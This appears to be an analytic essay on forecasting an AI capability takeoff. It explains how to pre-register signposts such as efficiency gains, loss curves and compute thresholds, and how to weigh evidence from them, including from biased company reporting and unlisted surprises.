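The proposal omits the rate of efficiency progress, which Tadepalli found to be the largest source of uncertainty about a software-driven explosion. Tadepalli also notes that existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

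Pretraining loss could fill part of the gap. It measures how badly a model predicts text before the reinforcement learning stage, so a lower loss is better. OpenAI published its loss curve in November 2026, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's. Loss falls both when companies use more compute and when methods improve, so the curves alone can't separate the scenarios. If companies also published the training compute behind each point, outsiders could work out how quickly the compute needed for a given loss was falling. That would still leave out reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress. Kaplan warns that a limit based on loss would be easy to game and push companies towards even more reinforcement learning.

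### Rules for using the set

Analysts should write down each threshold, date and likelihood before they see the reading. Otherwise they can choose whichever measure suits their favoured scenario. Suppose five independent measures each have an 80% chance of a "yes" in a takeoff and a 20% chance under compute-bound progress. A "yes" on a measure chosen in advance favours takeoff by 4 to 1. But at least one of the five will read "yes" in 67% of compute-bound futures and nearly all takeoffs, so a "yes" picked out afterwards favours takeoff by only about 1.5 to 1.

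The think tank IFP applies the same idea to policy. It proposes specifying in advance which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks, and at what level. A company that passed a threshold would have incentives to move resources from that research to other work, such as developing new applications. Agreeing on the response beforehand makes it harder to argue later that the threshold never mattered.

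The threshold needs checking against current practice. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* cites Kaplan's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ calculations in training. A total of 10²⁶ is only about 30 times what DeepSeek-V3 used in 2024. A signpost based on the number of training runs above 10²⁶ would have missed most of the year's Claude models and might have made Anthropic appear to have stalled.

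Each signpost also needs a named source, so that nobody can later choose between conflicting figures. For the worked example, the entries might look like this:

| Indicator | Source | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Training runs at equal compute budgets, which an outside evaluator such as METR checks | The company may redact the results |
| Tracking | Company filings for compute, Epoch AI for capability | Filings may combine experiments with final training |
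| Falling returns | Companies' tests on models of several sizes | Companies have little reason to publish bad news |
| Halt | Government orders and company statements | Secret training could continue |

The value of a distorted source as evidence depends on which way its owner wants to distort it. Suppose a company would report 40% of its true "yes" results on efficiency as "no" because a "yes" might trigger restrictions. A reported "yes" still favours takeoff over compute-bound progress by 4 to 1, but a reported "no" counts against takeoff by only 1.7 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. If the company instead wants to impress investors and reports 30% of its true "no" results as "yes", a reported "no" still counts against takeoff by 4 to 1, but a reported "yes" favours it by only 2 to 1. Anthropic had both motives in late 2026, since it was preparing to sell shares while its chief executive was calling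 for the industry to slow down. Analysts should estimate both kinds of distortion in advance and assign separate likelihoods to "not published".

When adding a scenario to the set, the analyst has to estimate the likelihood of every indicator under it and check the pairs again. Suppose the new scenario is the one in which AI improves only on tasks that software can check. No indicator in the example would favour takeoff over this scenario by 3 to 1, so the analyst would need another, such as progress on tasks that only people can judge.

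Indicators also need new ratings when the measurements change. Because the abilities that Kinniment and colleagues test are getting harder to measure, a flat score in 2027 may deserve less weight than one in 2025. The old ratings should stay on file with their dates, because changing them after a disappointing result would defeat the purpose of writing them down.

### What a fixed list misses

A fixed list can't include events that nobody has imagined, which may provide some of the most important evidence. Newman tried to allow for this by making unexpected breakthroughs a signpost. But without a definition of "breakthrough", people who already believe in the fast path will find one every year, and sceptics will find none.

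An event can be evidence even if it was not on the list. An analyst can keep a log of surprises and estimate how likely each one was under every scenario, as with any other reading. But people notice striking events and forget the rest. Suppose an analyst follows 50 kinds of unlisted event, all independent, each with a 20% chance of happening in a takeoff and 2% under compute-bound progress. One such event looks like evidence of 10 to 1 for takeoff. However, at least one will occur in 64% of compute-bound futures, so finding at least one favors takeoff by only about 1.6 to 1. A takeoff should produce about ten, so finding just one after a thorough search would be strong evidence against it.

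Several surprises are more useful than a single anecdote, and the log should record how widely the analyst looked for them. If the same kind of surprise seems likely to recur, the analyst can add it to the list of signposts with a threshold, a date and a source. Only later occurrences should count as readings of the new signpost, because the analyst chose its threshold after seeing the first one.
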